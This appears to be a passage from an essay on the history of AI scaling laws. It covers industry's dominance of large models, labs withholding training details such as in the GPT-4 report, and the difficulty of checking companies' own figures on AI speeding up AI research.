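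By 2022, companies were building almost all very large models. Hoffmann and colleagues listed Chinchilla and five of the largest conventional language models. Companies had built all six. Google, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and DeepMind had each built at least one, and Microsoft and Nvidia had built another together. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson calculated in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

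Companies then began to publish less. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, training compute, hardware, dataset and training method. The report included a graph showing how well OpenAI had predicted the model's loss, but it gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers can see that the forecast worked, but they cannot place the points on the same scale as the earlier OpenAI and DeepMind experiments. OpenAI's later charts for its reasoning models had no numbers on the compute axis.

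Both of OpenAI's reasons are plausible. DeepMind's better rule for dividing compute helped about as much as doubling or tripling the hardware, and every competitor could use it once DeepMind published it. A company that finds another improvement of that size has a strong commercial reason to keep it secret. Publishing it would also help other developers, including less cautious ones, build more capable systems. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can no longer tell whether returns to compute at the frontier still follow the published curves.

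### Laboratories measuring their own automation

As with scaling laws, the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research now comes largely from the companies doing the research. Anthropic reported the fourfold gain from Claude and the rise in merged code, and OpenAI reported the growth in compute used for AI coding. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper and later helped found Anthropic.

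These figures are harder to check than a loss curve. Anyone with enough hardware can train a series of models on public text and see whether the loss falls as OpenAI or DeepMind described. But only the company has the records of who wrote which code, how much human help a task needed and which experiments led to a better model. It also decides what counts as a contribution by the AI. Its interests could bias the figure either way, since a high one may impress investors and customers but also attract regulators.

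Outsiders have also made some measurements, such as METR's survey of technical workers and the trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers. Neither measures how much faster a whole laboratory produces better models with AI tools.

The history of scaling laws is only one case of companies answering a theoretical question. The four papers are not independent examples, because OpenAI's researchers knew Baidu's results and DeepMind's researchers set out to revisit OpenAI's. The case is also easy to remember because the experiments worked. Companies may have looked for other regularities, found none and published nothing.

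There is some reason to expect companies to measure a quantity carefully when the use of a large budget depends on it. One such quantity is how far extra researchers can replace extra compute, since a laboratory pays for both. It is also one of the main unknowns in the dispute over an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomized experiment, but outsiders cannot run it at a laboratory's scale. They would learn the result only if a laboratory ran the experiment and published it.
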